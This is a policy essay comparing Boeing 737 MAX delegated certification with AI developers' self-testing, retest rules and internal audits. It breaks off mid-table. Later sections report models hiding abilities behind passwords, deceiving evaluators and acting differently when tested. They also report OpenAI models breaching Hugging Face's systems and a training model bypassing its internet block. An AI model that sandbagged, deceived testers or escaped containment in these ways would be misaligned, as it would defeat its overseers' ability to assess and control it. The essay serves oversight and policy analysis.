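Parts of the restructuring had not taken effect. Some engineering unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Boeing also audited each engineering member's work for the FAA once a year, and the member's company supervisor took part. Because that supervisor had authority over the member's pay and career, the panel questioned whether the supervisor's role in the audit would erode the member's independence.

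Employees outside the unit also feared retaliation. Managers who handled appraisals and discipline might have to investigate safety reports too, possibly from their own reporting chain, and this made some employees hesitate to report anything. Boeing had opened a confidential reporting portal, Speak Up, in 2019, but employees doubted that it protected their anonymity and preferred to go to their managers. They may also have trusted some managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers received. This is probably its most worrying finding, because the engineers who questioned MCAS had also raised their doubts inside the company, and the doubts went no further.

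The separation also made some employees reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members at all, and led some to regard a heated technical argument as interference. Delegation makes sense mainly because unit members know the aircraft well, and they will know it less well if their colleagues avoid them. The panel asked Boeing to make clear that unit members may still mentor engineers and help them develop their evidence.

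The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether these changes were working, and Boeing had none. The review also reflected poorly on the FAA, whose staff described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Unit members achieve little by resisting Boeing if the FAA then gives in to the company.

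### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug, which fills the space for an exit the airline does not need. The aircraft was climbing through 14,830 feet, about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) reports that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug on 18 September 2023 to repair some rivets without making the required record, and that someone closed it the next day without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for particular technicians, none of whom was working at the time. Because there was no record, no quality inspector checked the work.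 The plug crept upward over 154 flights before it came off, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators never learned who had closed the plug, and that even one of the bolts could have prevented the accident.

The NTSB blamed Boeing rather than its workers, finding that the company had not given them the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its process for removing parts. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with that process, and judged Boeing's safety management system inadequate over the two years before the accident. That system was voluntary at the time, but the FAA has since required Boeing to have one in place by May 2027.

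The Alaska accident was a failure of production, not design approval, because an aircraft built to the approved design would have kept its door plug. The reforms that require manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS, or to test their assumptions about pilots, could not have prevented it.

The FAA must have issued this aircraft's airworthiness certificate itself, because the airline took delivery on 31 October 2023, almost four years after the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for the MAX. The accident therefore does not show that Boeing's unit members had approved a bad aircraft, as the airline blog View from the Wing correctly argues in defence of delegation. But unit members would not necessarily have done better. A final inspection is a poor way to find a fault left weeks earlier in a part of the aircraft that there was no record of anyone touching. Jennifer Homendy,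 who chairs the NTSB, called the FAA "the absolute last barrier of defense" and asked where it had been. The FAA's inspection relied on Boeing's records, as a unit member's would have.

### The attempt to return the certificates in 2023

In February 2022, the FAA took back from Boeing the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 787s. The aircraft had problems where sections of its fuselage joined. Boeing's engineers required workers to fill any gap there of more than five thousandths of an inch, but Boeing found that it had delivered aircraft with larger gaps left unfilled. It stopped deliveries for a total of nearly two years.

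In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing issue the certificates for both aircraft again. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined that request and is the most useful evidence on how the FAA makes these decisions. When the auditors asked for the criteria Boeing had to meet, the FAA said that criteria existed but could not produce them.

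The official who drafted the request believed that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved over more than 900 inspections. The auditors' regression on that official's own 737 data showed the average number of issues per inspection rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more issues per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. Inspectors may have become better at finding faults, so the rise doesn't prove that Boeing was building worse aircraft, but the data don't support the claim of steady improvement. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections.

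The managers who supported the request also did not know that the FAA was investigating claims of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members. Boeing had reported 34 such allegations. The FAA had closed 14 of them after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. This mattered particularly for airworthiness certificates, because FAA managers themselves thought that unit members were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, since it is the last step before Boeing can deliver an aircraft. When Boeing's unit did the inspections, the company could submit an aircraft at any time and leave a member too little time to inspect it. The FAA had made Boeing schedule inspections in advance, which removed that source of pressure.

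Those managers had one good argument. The FAA could not find out whether Boeing's changes to protect its unit members worked until the members were doing final inspections again. But that justifies a limited trial, and hardly justifies handing back all the final inspections.

The door plug blew out before senior officials had approved the request. Nine months later, the Inspector General recommended that the FAA set "specific and measurable criteria" for Boeing to meet before the FAA returned the power, including some from the team overseeing Boeing's ODA. The FAA agreed and promised to set them by 30 September 2025.

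### Alternating weeks

Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternating weeks on 29 September 2025, one day before that deadline. The FAA said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality thoroughly, but its announcement listed no criteria. Its July 2026 announcement, which reported "comparable production quality findings" over eight months and gave the whole task back to Boeing, listed none either.

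The experiment was useful because both teams inspected the same types of aircraft, from the same factories, over the same months, so a change in Boeing's production would have affected both sets of results about equally. If unit members had been lenient, they would probably have recorded fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors did, and eight months should have been long enough for a large gap to appear. The result is therefore decent evidence that Boeing's staff, in those months, were not much more lenient than the FAA's about common faults.

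The trial is much weaker evidence about rare, serious faults. Suppose Boeing's unit certified 200 aircraft during its weeks, and one aircraft in 200 reached the end of the line with a fault as bad as the missing bolts. (Both figures are illustrative, as the FAA has not given the number of aircraft.) Even if FAA inspectors caught every such fault and Boeing's staff caught none, the expected difference would be only one faulty aircraft caught. There would also be a 37% chance that none of Boeing's 200 had the fault, in which case the trial could not have exposed the weakness. The two teams could also have agreed because both missed the same faults, and the FAA did miss the absent bolts when it certified the Alaska aircraft.

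Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that it would get the power back if they went well, so its managers had good reason not to pressure unit members during the trial. Pressure is more likely to return later, when deliveries are behind and nobody is comparing the results. Counting the faults found would reveal pressure only if it had already changed what members wrote down.

A smaller problem is that Boeing has a lot of control over when an aircraft is ready for its final inspection, so it could in principle have held a troublesome one for a particular week. Nothing suggests that it did. A stricter test would have had both teams inspect the same aircraft without seeing each other's findings. The FAA's announcements don't describe such a test.

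The FAA does not appear to have published the data. Its announcement contains no counts of aircraft or faults, and does not explain what "comparable" meant or how big a difference would have led the agency to keep the power. The conclusion may well be right, but nobody outside the FAA and Boeing can check it. That matters more than usual because the same agency had described an improvement in 2023 that its own figures contradicted, and outsiders found out only because the Inspector General asked for the figures.

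### Two readings of the return

Supporters such as the blog View from the Wing argue that FAA inspectors should examine critical design judgements and production trends instead of repeating routine checks at the end of the line. The blog adds that the FAA can always take the power back, as it did in 2019, and that Boeing has the strongest incentive of anyone to get this right, given what its failures have cost. The incentive argument is the weakest, because Boeing had nearly as much to lose before the crashes. The argument about inspectors' time is good, and the door plug failure supports it. An inspector watching the assembly line, or looking for work without records, would have had a better chance of catching that fault than one looking over the finished aircraft.

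However, it only holds if the FAA is good at monitoring the assembly line. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the agency audited Boeing and its suppliers more than 300 times over three years, when its own rules required 54 audits, and the production problems persisted. Inspectors largely chose what to check based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They seldom worked outside the first shift on weekdays, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. At the 737 factory, they recorded 107 inspection and testing breaches and classed three as systemic. One of the breaches they classed as isolated involved faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. Boeing often did not have to look for the root cause of breaches classed as isolated.

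Since the door-plug accident, the FAA has put more inspectors in the factories and says it has carried out an unprecedented number of unannounced audits. It also accepted all 16 of the Inspector General's recommendations. But it gave itself until September 2027 to work out whether its enforcement database could identify repeated faults, which inspectors were tracking with spreadsheets and memory. The FAA let Boeing issue certificates again 14 months before that deadline, on the grounds that its inspectors would be more useful elsewhere, in work where the database would be one of their main tools.

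Critics in Congress think the FAA is too eager. In *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, Senator Tammy Duckworth, who then chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, accused the agency of "seeking to recreate the type of permissive policies" that preceded the crashes. That accusation goes too far when applied to the certificates, because the power to issue them played no part in the approval of MCAS. Her complaint that the FAA habitually treats systemic problems as isolated is much better supported.

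In April 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised a more precise objection in a letter to the FAA. It concerned the authorisation for Boeing's whole ODA unit, which covers design work as well as finished aircraft. In 2022 the FAA had renewed it for three years instead of the usual five. Ian Won, who then managed the Boeing oversight office, told the company that the FAA expected to verify improvements before the next renewal, including on interference and the independence of unit members. Cantwell asked the FAA to analyse whether Boeing had met those conditions and to provide the criteria for returning any further powers.

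The renewal in May was again for three years, which suggests that the agency, to its credit, still wanted to supervise Boeing fairly closely. Its public announcements of the renewal don't state whether Boeing had met the 2022 conditions, so Cantwell's question is still fair.

As View from the Wing pointed out in July 2026, the return of the certificates does not let Boeing approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the aircraft. The FAA must decide on those amended type certificates, though Boeing's unit members make some of the supporting findings. These two approvals test the 2020 reforms much more closely than anything in the alternating weeks did, because they raise the questions on which the first MAX approval went wrong: whether Boeing fully describes each change, and whether a unit member who learns of a bad simulator result passes it on. The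 eight months of comparable inspections provide almost no evidence on either question.

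## How closely does AI self-testing resemble delegated certification?

Readers of an AI developer's system card have to ask whether the company has described its product fully and whether an employee who saw a bad test result passed it on. Much the same questions remain about the next MAX approvals. Writers on AI policy have cited the MAX since at least 2020. They use the comparison for different purposes, and some of them get the aviation record wrong in ways that affect their arguments.

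### Who has compared the two, and why

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete for clients, while the government would set the results they had to achieve and audit their work. The paper uses the MAX as a warning about self-regulation, and concludes that independent firms should do the checking and that governments must pay for proper supervision of those firms. Clark and Hadfield both had posts at OpenAI, and Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

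Their account dates the switch from individual designees to company units to 2004, a year before the FAA published the rule and five years before it finished the change. It also attributes the crashes to delegation without mentioning the withheld information or the outdated rules. Their evidence suggests the older system had problems too. FAA audits from 2005 to 2008 found 45 failures in the certification of safety systems that the agency had missed, including an engine part with no evidence that anyone had run critical tests on it. The FAA had barely begun to introduce company units in those years, so individual designees were probably responsible for many of the 45.

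Clark and Hadfield also imagine a safety company, spun out of a manufacturer, meant to guarantee that new aircraft are safe and that typical pilots can learn to fly them within a day. Boeing managers would not have set its staff's pay, but the staff would still have relied on Boeing for the facts about MCAS. The one-day goal is also uncomfortably close to the training promise that gave Boeing a reason to play MCAS down. Clark and Hadfield offer credit rating agencies, whose customers are the companies they rate, as another cautionary example. After errors damaged its reputation, the agency S&P recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Independence from the manufacturer's managers is valuable, but independent testers can still want to please their clients.

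Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite the crashes in support of outside auditors with deep access to AI companies' confidential information. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from such a market. Their figures need some correction:

- They write that Boeing certified 96% of the MAX's parts itself, but the best figure for the MAX is 87%, and it counts certification tasks rather than parts.
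- The 39% who reported undue pressure worked across all of Boeing's airliners, not just the MAX.
- The 29% who feared consequences were worried about reporting undue pressure, whereas the paper has them worried about reporting safety concerns.

Even with the corrected figures, the conflict of interest is serious. The paper's main lesson is that auditors must be genuinely independent. This fits the record only in part, because the FAA's own engineers studied MCAS after the Lion Air crash and found no violation of the rules. The paper's warning that overseers without technical expertise become "rubber stamps" fits better.

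While those two papers treat aviation mainly as a warning, *Certified Safe* (2024) treats it as a model to copy. It proposes a Federal AI Administration that would have to approve the largest models before training and again before release. The developer and the agency would agree on a list of requirements and a plan of experiments, as Boeing and the FAA do for a type certificate. In the paper's outline of the FAA's process, the applicant supplies the evidence and the agency verifies it. By the end of the MAX's certification, however, Boeing's unit members had taken over most of the verifying. A new AI agency would soon face the same temptation to delegate, because it would be short of specialists and under pressure to move quickly.

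*Certified Safe* also discusses the MAX alongside Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Boeing did admit that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, but much of what went wrong was silence or understatement that broke no rule. An agency that looked only for falsified tests would have missed this. (The report also puts the grounding of the MAX 9 in March 2024. It happened in January, straight after the door plug blew out.)

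### One release decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Among other risks, it had to judge whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The company has two capability thresholds for this risk, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In the system card, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic sets both thresholds itself, in a published document called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and can rewrite them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that CB-2 used to describe a model that assisted "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it looks like a higher threshold,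 since a model might help a team a lot without replacing the best experts in the world. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, because a more specific threshold is easier to test against, but it needed nobody's permission. When Boeing wanted relief from a rule during the MAX programme, it had to ask the FAA for an exemption, which the FAA granted.

Anthropic's staff also chose the tests and ran them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes evaluations that the company carried out under its own policy. The CB-2 question depends heavily on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model and then assess what it gave them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on a later model, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on the model's failure in these sessions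 to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May.

Red-teaming is probably the right method, because the threshold is whether a model can replace an expert, and another expert is well placed to judge that. But outsiders cannot rerun the test, and its result depends on which experts the company recruited, how long they had and what they counted as useful help.

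Anthropic then judged the results, partly by comparing them with those of its earlier models. It rated Opus 5's alignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) as very low, the same rating it had given Claude Fable 5, because it judged Opus 5 no more capable overall and found no new worrying tendencies in it. It also concluded that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, because the model had done worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test.

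This is much like the reasoning behind an amended type certificate, where the applicant has to prove only what has changed. It saves a lot of work and is sound if the earlier judgement was right. But the earlier judgement on novel weapons had become less certain. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Mythos 5, called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this doubt, whereas Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS did not reveal how much it depended on assumptions about pilots.

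Outsiders checked much less. The June card's summary of the chemical and biological judgement cites no outside test. The card does report that testing by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was consistent with a conclusion about a different risk. MCNAIR could examine only the published version of Anthropic's argument. According to Brundage and colleagues, even the best current practice in AI reaches only the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them.

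### The two processes side by side

| Step | Boeing 737 MAX | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Federal regulations; the FAA decided which ones applied | Thresholds that Anthropic wrote and can reword |
| Showing of compliance | Boeing's engineers produced analyses, simulator sessions and flight tests | Anthropic's staff chose and ran the evaluations |
| Finding | An FAA specialist or a Boeing unit member acting for the FAA decided whether the evidence met the rule | Anthropic decided whether the model had crossed each threshold |
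| Review | The Boeing oversight office supervised the unit, though thinly | No authority had to review the judgement; outsiders could read the card |
| Certificate | The FAA issued an amended type certificate, which Boeing needed before it could sell the aircraft | None; Anthropic published the card and released the model |
| Continuing surveillance | The FAA could order changes or ground the fleet | Anthropic can add safeguards, change the model or withdraw it |

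The two processes are most alike in the showing of compliance, because in both the maker tests its own product. They differ in the finding of compliance. A Boeing unit member had a legal duty to the FAA, though the system protected that duty weakly, while the Anthropic employees who judged Opus 5 acted only for the company. The term "delegated certification" therefore makes what AI developers do sound better than it is.

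European product law is a closer match. Brundage and colleagues describe how manufacturers of many products may declare that a product meets the safety rules and put the CE mark on it. They must test against agreed standards, keep detailed technical records and accept legal responsibility if the product is unsafe. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design. An AI developer's system card resembles the manufacturer's declaration, but it isn't based on agreed standards, and outside review isn't compulsory for dangerous cases.

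### What the differences change

Public authorities generally have not delegated the testing of AI models to developers or kept any of the findings for themselves, although some laws now require developers to assess and report risks. This mostly makes AI self-testing the weaker arrangement. The FAA could keep the stabilizer analysis for its own engineers, and in 2019 it could take away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, but an AI regulator would have no comparable power to take back. One advantage of having no regulator is that nobody is misled about who did the checking, because a system card carries only the developer's name. Foreign authorities, by contrast, relied on the FAA's certificate for the MAX without knowing how few of the findings the FAA had made.

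AI developers also have more discretion because there are no agreed hazard classes or failure probabilities for AI. *Certified Safe* gives examples of how precise FAA rules can be. Once a twin-engined airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. For commercial space launches, the expected number of casualties must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one per ten thousand launches. No equivalent figure exists for the risk that a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen. Two honest teams could reach different answers on CB-2 from the same red-teaming notes, and no numerical limit prevents a team whose employer wants to release the model from choosing the convenient answer.

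Testing alone could hardly supply the number. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in ten thousand, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Nobody can fly that many test flights for each hazard, so aircraft makers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts. An AI developer can easily run 30,000 prompts, but the results are useful evidence only if the prompts resemble what an attacker would type. A chance bird strike probably damaged the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor, whereas an attacker can keep trying until something works. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point that hired hackers can show defences are weak by breaking in, but if they fail, a more skilled attacker might still succeed. A CB-2 judgement that rests on what red-teamers failed to obtain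 has the same limitation.

However, a numerical rating can also depend on judgement. Boeing's rating of MCAS looked rigorous but rested on a guess about how pilots would react. An AI developer that writes "much less clear" at least tells readers it is making a judgement.

AI also has no long accident record that people can use to correct mistaken judgements. When an aircraft crashes, people know within hours, and investigators can usually work out why. If a model gave useful advice to someone making a weapon, investigators might never connect the two. *Certified Safe* warns that regulators without much experience may set standards on the false belief that no future harm will be much worse than past ones. This weakens the case for trusting developers' judgements and, equally, those of a new agency.

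A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Certified Safe* reports experiments in which ordinary chatbots deceived the people evaluating them. Researchers have also trained models to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password, which shows that a model can hide an ability from ordinary testing. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the emissions test, but a model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Anthropic considered this problem for Opus 5 and concluded that the "covert capabilities" it had observed did not reduce its confidence in the assessment compared with earlier models.

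Aviation has a milder version of this problem, since the FAA's test pilots flew the MAX with a working sensor. A better-designed test would have exposed the danger, because MCAS could not distinguish a certification flight from a passenger flight. An AI model might recognize that it is being tested, so making the test more realistic may not be enough. This is a reason to rely less on test scores, whoever runs the tests. It probably affects outside testers most, since many of them see only a model's answers, while the developer can also study its internal workings and the versions saved during training.

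The difference that most favours developers is that they can change or withdraw a model quickly. Fixing the MAX took many months, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can block a type of request, or switch the model off, within hours. A mistake made before release should therefore do less harm than a mistake in an aircraft design, which is a fair argument for lighter approval than the FAA requires.

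That advantage has limits. A developer cannot recall a stolen model or an open-weight model, whose files anyone may copy, and it cannot take back instructions that a user has already read. A developer may also be unwilling to withdraw a model. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash but chose not to, and an AI company, unlike the FAA, would lose revenue by withdrawing a popular model.

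Test results also go out of date when a system changes quickly, much as Boeing's earlier descriptions of MCAS did after its 2016 redesign. Brundage and colleagues think an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers have set their own rules for when to test again. Under the policy described in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a changed model needed new tests if it was notably more capable, which meant at least a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or if six months of further training and other improvements had built up. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so no new tests were required, though Anthropic ran some automated ones anyway. The rule is reasonable but, like the FAA's rule for derivative aircraft, it could miss the combined effect of separate changes, although the six-month clause helps by catching small improvements that add up.

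Finally, the people at risk are different. Brundage and colleagues point out that the aviation industry largely shares the public's interest in safety, since few people would fly if flying were dangerous. Boeing's mistakes harmed its customers and their passengers, and cost the company heavily. According to *Certified Safe*, the large-scale risks of AI are spread over whole populations while developers take most of the rewards. The victims of a weapon made with a model's help might never have used the model. Commercial self-interest did not stop Boeing from misjudging MCAS, and it gives AI developers a weaker incentive to prevent harm.

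*Certified Safe* argues that AI developers would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with an approval agency, if one existed, because they need to release new models so often. Boeing rarely needs approval for a new design, which might explain why it took more risks with the FAA. This seems plausible, but frequent releases also mean frequent deadlines. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses this pressure in a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure".

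### Are developers the best people to test?

Developers often argue that nobody else could do the testing as well. They know how they trained the model, can test it without its safeguards, and can train it further on a dangerous task to find out how good it could become. An outsider who types questions into the finished product may badly underestimate what the model can do. The same argument persuaded aviation authorities to delegate certification work, and it was correct but incomplete.

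But part of the developer's advantage is access, which the developer could share. *Certified Safe* proposes giving its agency full access to each trained model so that the agency could repeat any experiment the company had run. Expertise can move too, and Clark and Hadfield hoped safety engineers would leave AI companies to start or join independent regulators. In some areas the developer is not the leading expert. A company that builds language models has to bring in people who understand pathogens, and governments know more than any company about how real attackers work. Brundage and colleagues note that outside hackers regularly find weaknesses that highly qualified security teams have missed in their own systems, although the hackers work best alongside those teams.

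The MAX record also undermines the argument that whoever is best placed to test a system is best placed to judge it. Boeing's own engineers and simulator session had found the weaknesses in MCAS. People who had a schedule to meet and shared the same assumptions misjudged those findings, and the FAA never saw the results that might have led it to disagree. An AI developer could likewise be the best tester of its models but a poor final judge of whether to release them.

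### Is aviation too mature to compare?

Another objection is that aviation is too far ahead of AI for the comparison to hold. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, whom *Certified Safe* quotes, argue that approval regulation belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks" and that AI does not fit it. *Certified Safe* takes the objection seriously and rates two of its own proposal's requirements, writing a complete list of safety conditions and proving that a model meets them, as problems that need much more work before the scheme could succeed.

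Researchers also disagree about how far to take such comparisons. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes three camps. Some think that the controls used in dangerous industries would transfer to AI with only small changes. Others have tried it. Rismani and colleagues applied two established hazard-analysis methods to machine-learning systems and found that the methods revealed hazards but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. A third group, whose approach Kierans and colleagues favour, would choose a different tool for each kind of harm.

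Kierans and colleagues think AI should borrow the documentation and "third-party validation" that aviation requires for its software under a standard called DO-178C. The MAX gives some reason for caution, because under delegation the person who validates a system for the FAA may work for the manufacturer. Thorough documentation also shows mainly that software does what its designers specified. MCAS worked as specified, but the design was flawed. An AI developer could likewise document every test perfectly and still have chosen the wrong tests.

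The objection about maturity is right about the numbers and is a good reason not to copy the FAA's system wholesale, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore the MAX. The approval went wrong where aviation was least mature, over a new function that few people understood. AI developers routinely face that situation, because their latest model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. Unlike most AI developers, Boeing also had to satisfy a regulator that could refuse to certify its product.

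## Which lessons apply inside a company that tests its own models?

Frontier models don't need a regulator's approval before release, so most of the checks that could catch a mistake have to happen inside the company. Some of Boeing's failures came from poor methods, which a company can correct without a new law. An AI developer could retest a model after changing it, check its own assumptions about people and safeguards, assess the whole system, and protect its testers from pressure by managers. These lessons all carry over from aviation to some extent, but some are much easier to apply than others.

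### Testing again after a change

Nobody updated the preliminary safety assessment after the 2016 redesign of MCAS, and AI developers change their products far more often than Boeing does. After testing a model, a company may train it further and release the new version. It may also connect the model to new tools or let it work for hours without asking anyone. These last two changes don't alter the model's weights, so a rule that covers only training will miss them.

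Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for full testing after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of improvements, and the executive responsible for the policy could order it at other times. Anthropic applied those numerical triggers to Claude Opus 4.1 but has since replaced them with its own judgement in the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed in public.

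Relying on judgement has some advantages, because a model can become more dangerous without a fourfold rise in anything. But the new trigger is partly circular, since someone has to test a changed model to learn whether it is significantly more capable. It is also unclear whether an old model with new tools would count as a new model.

As another protection, the 2025 policy required Anthropic to judge whether a model would stay below a threshold even after ordinary improvements in how people used it. This margin helps only if the first test measured the model's full ability, which is hard. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of greatly underestimating the models' abilities was low.

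OpenAI ties its checks to stages instead. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. These checks should apply when staff first give a research model access to company systems, but they could miss an upgrade within one stage.

Brundage and colleagues propose a better approach, in which each finding has conditions attached and lapses when one of them fails. A tester would write that a model is below the threshold with specified tools, for tasks of up to an hour, and with a specified filter switched on. Anyone who wanted to change the tools would know that doing so would void the clearance.

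### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model on a set of computer-attack tasks and sets its capability threshold at 50% of tasks solved. (All numbers here are invented.) On 1 March the model solves 38%, so the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. On 1 June the company gives the same model a better tool for running code and lets it retry failed steps. The model could now solve 56%, but nobody has rerun the test.

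If the company retests only after a fourfold rise in the computing power used in training or six months of improvements, the June update does not trigger a test, because that computing power has not changed. The next test comes on 1 September, so for three months customers have a model above the threshold with safeguards meant for a model below it.

Now suppose the company runs a quick test whenever it adds a new tool, before customers get the update. Staff run 40 of the 200 tasks, chosen at random, and if the model solves 18 or more, they hold the update and run the full set. The improved model would reach 18 about 96% of the time, so the company would almost certainly find out in June. But even if the new tool had made no difference, the quick test would have led to a full one about a fifth of the time.

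Managers who disliked the delays could raise the mark from 18 to 20. That would cut the false alarm rate to about 6%, but also lower the chance of catching the dangerous update to about 85%. Choosing the mark is a safety decision, even if it looks administrative, and a company should make it before it knows which release depends on it.

The lesson of repeating tests after a change applies even better to AI than to aircraft, because running 40 automated tasks is far cheaper than repeating a flight test. It is harder to follow when testing for biological weapons risks, where the evidence depends on experts spending many hours with the model. A company could not repeat that work for every change, so it would have to decide in advance which changes justify it.

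### Untimed assumptions

Boeing's rating of MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would react, and an AI developer's safety case may depend on its staff in the same way. The company may say that monitoring software will notice a misbehaving model and someone will then stop it. Events at OpenAI in 2026 allow an unusually exact comparison between such a plan and what happened.

In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, explained that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered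 every run in which a model used tools, so anyone at OpenAI who took "we monitor our models" to include that test was wrong.

OpenAI then extended the monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it watched. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

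On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings, bypassed the block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. The alert came well within the system's target time, but staff took far longer to respond than the August standard allows, if that standard applied. OpenAI may have put this alert in a lower category.

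OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November announcement. This will help a lot if the September delay was technical, but much less if staff spent most of that time working out what had happened and whether they had the authority to stop an expensive run. Unannounced drills with realistic, ambiguous alerts would show how long those steps take.

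Developers also assume that their staff understand the work they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company figures showing that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he "barely" looks at raw code any more. It also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while reviewers' comments per line had fallen.

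That evidence is only suggestive. Reviewers may comment less because the code has improved, and open-source projects may not work like the companies. But it is reason enough to test human approval before relying on it as a safeguard. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as a student defends a thesis. If they cannot, they would have to stop the work, and any release that depends on it, until they can. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that requires this.

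The lesson about testing how people react may carry over most directly. Boeing needed to know how airline pilots of very different ability around the world would react, while a developer can time its own staff on any working day. Filters against misuse are harder to test because attackers learn, and a filter that worked last month may fail this month.

### The model and everything around it

Nobody at the FAA had a full picture of MCAS, because each office knew only part of it. An AI developer can make a similar mistake by testing a model thoroughly but saying little about the tools, networks and people around it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from one part in isolation.

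In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI said that the models involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were running with "reduced cyber refusals", so they declined fewer hacking requests than usual. Testers have a good reason to do this, because they can learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But it also meant that the test needed better containment than the finished product would. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. An assessment that covered only the released product, with its refusals in place, would have missed these problems.

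*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the things a company should check into three levels. Checks at each level miss something, and findings at some levels go out of date faster than at others.

| Level | What auditors check | What they can miss | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals, filters | Theft of the model's weights | Fast |
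| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response | How often attacks on the model succeed | Moderately |
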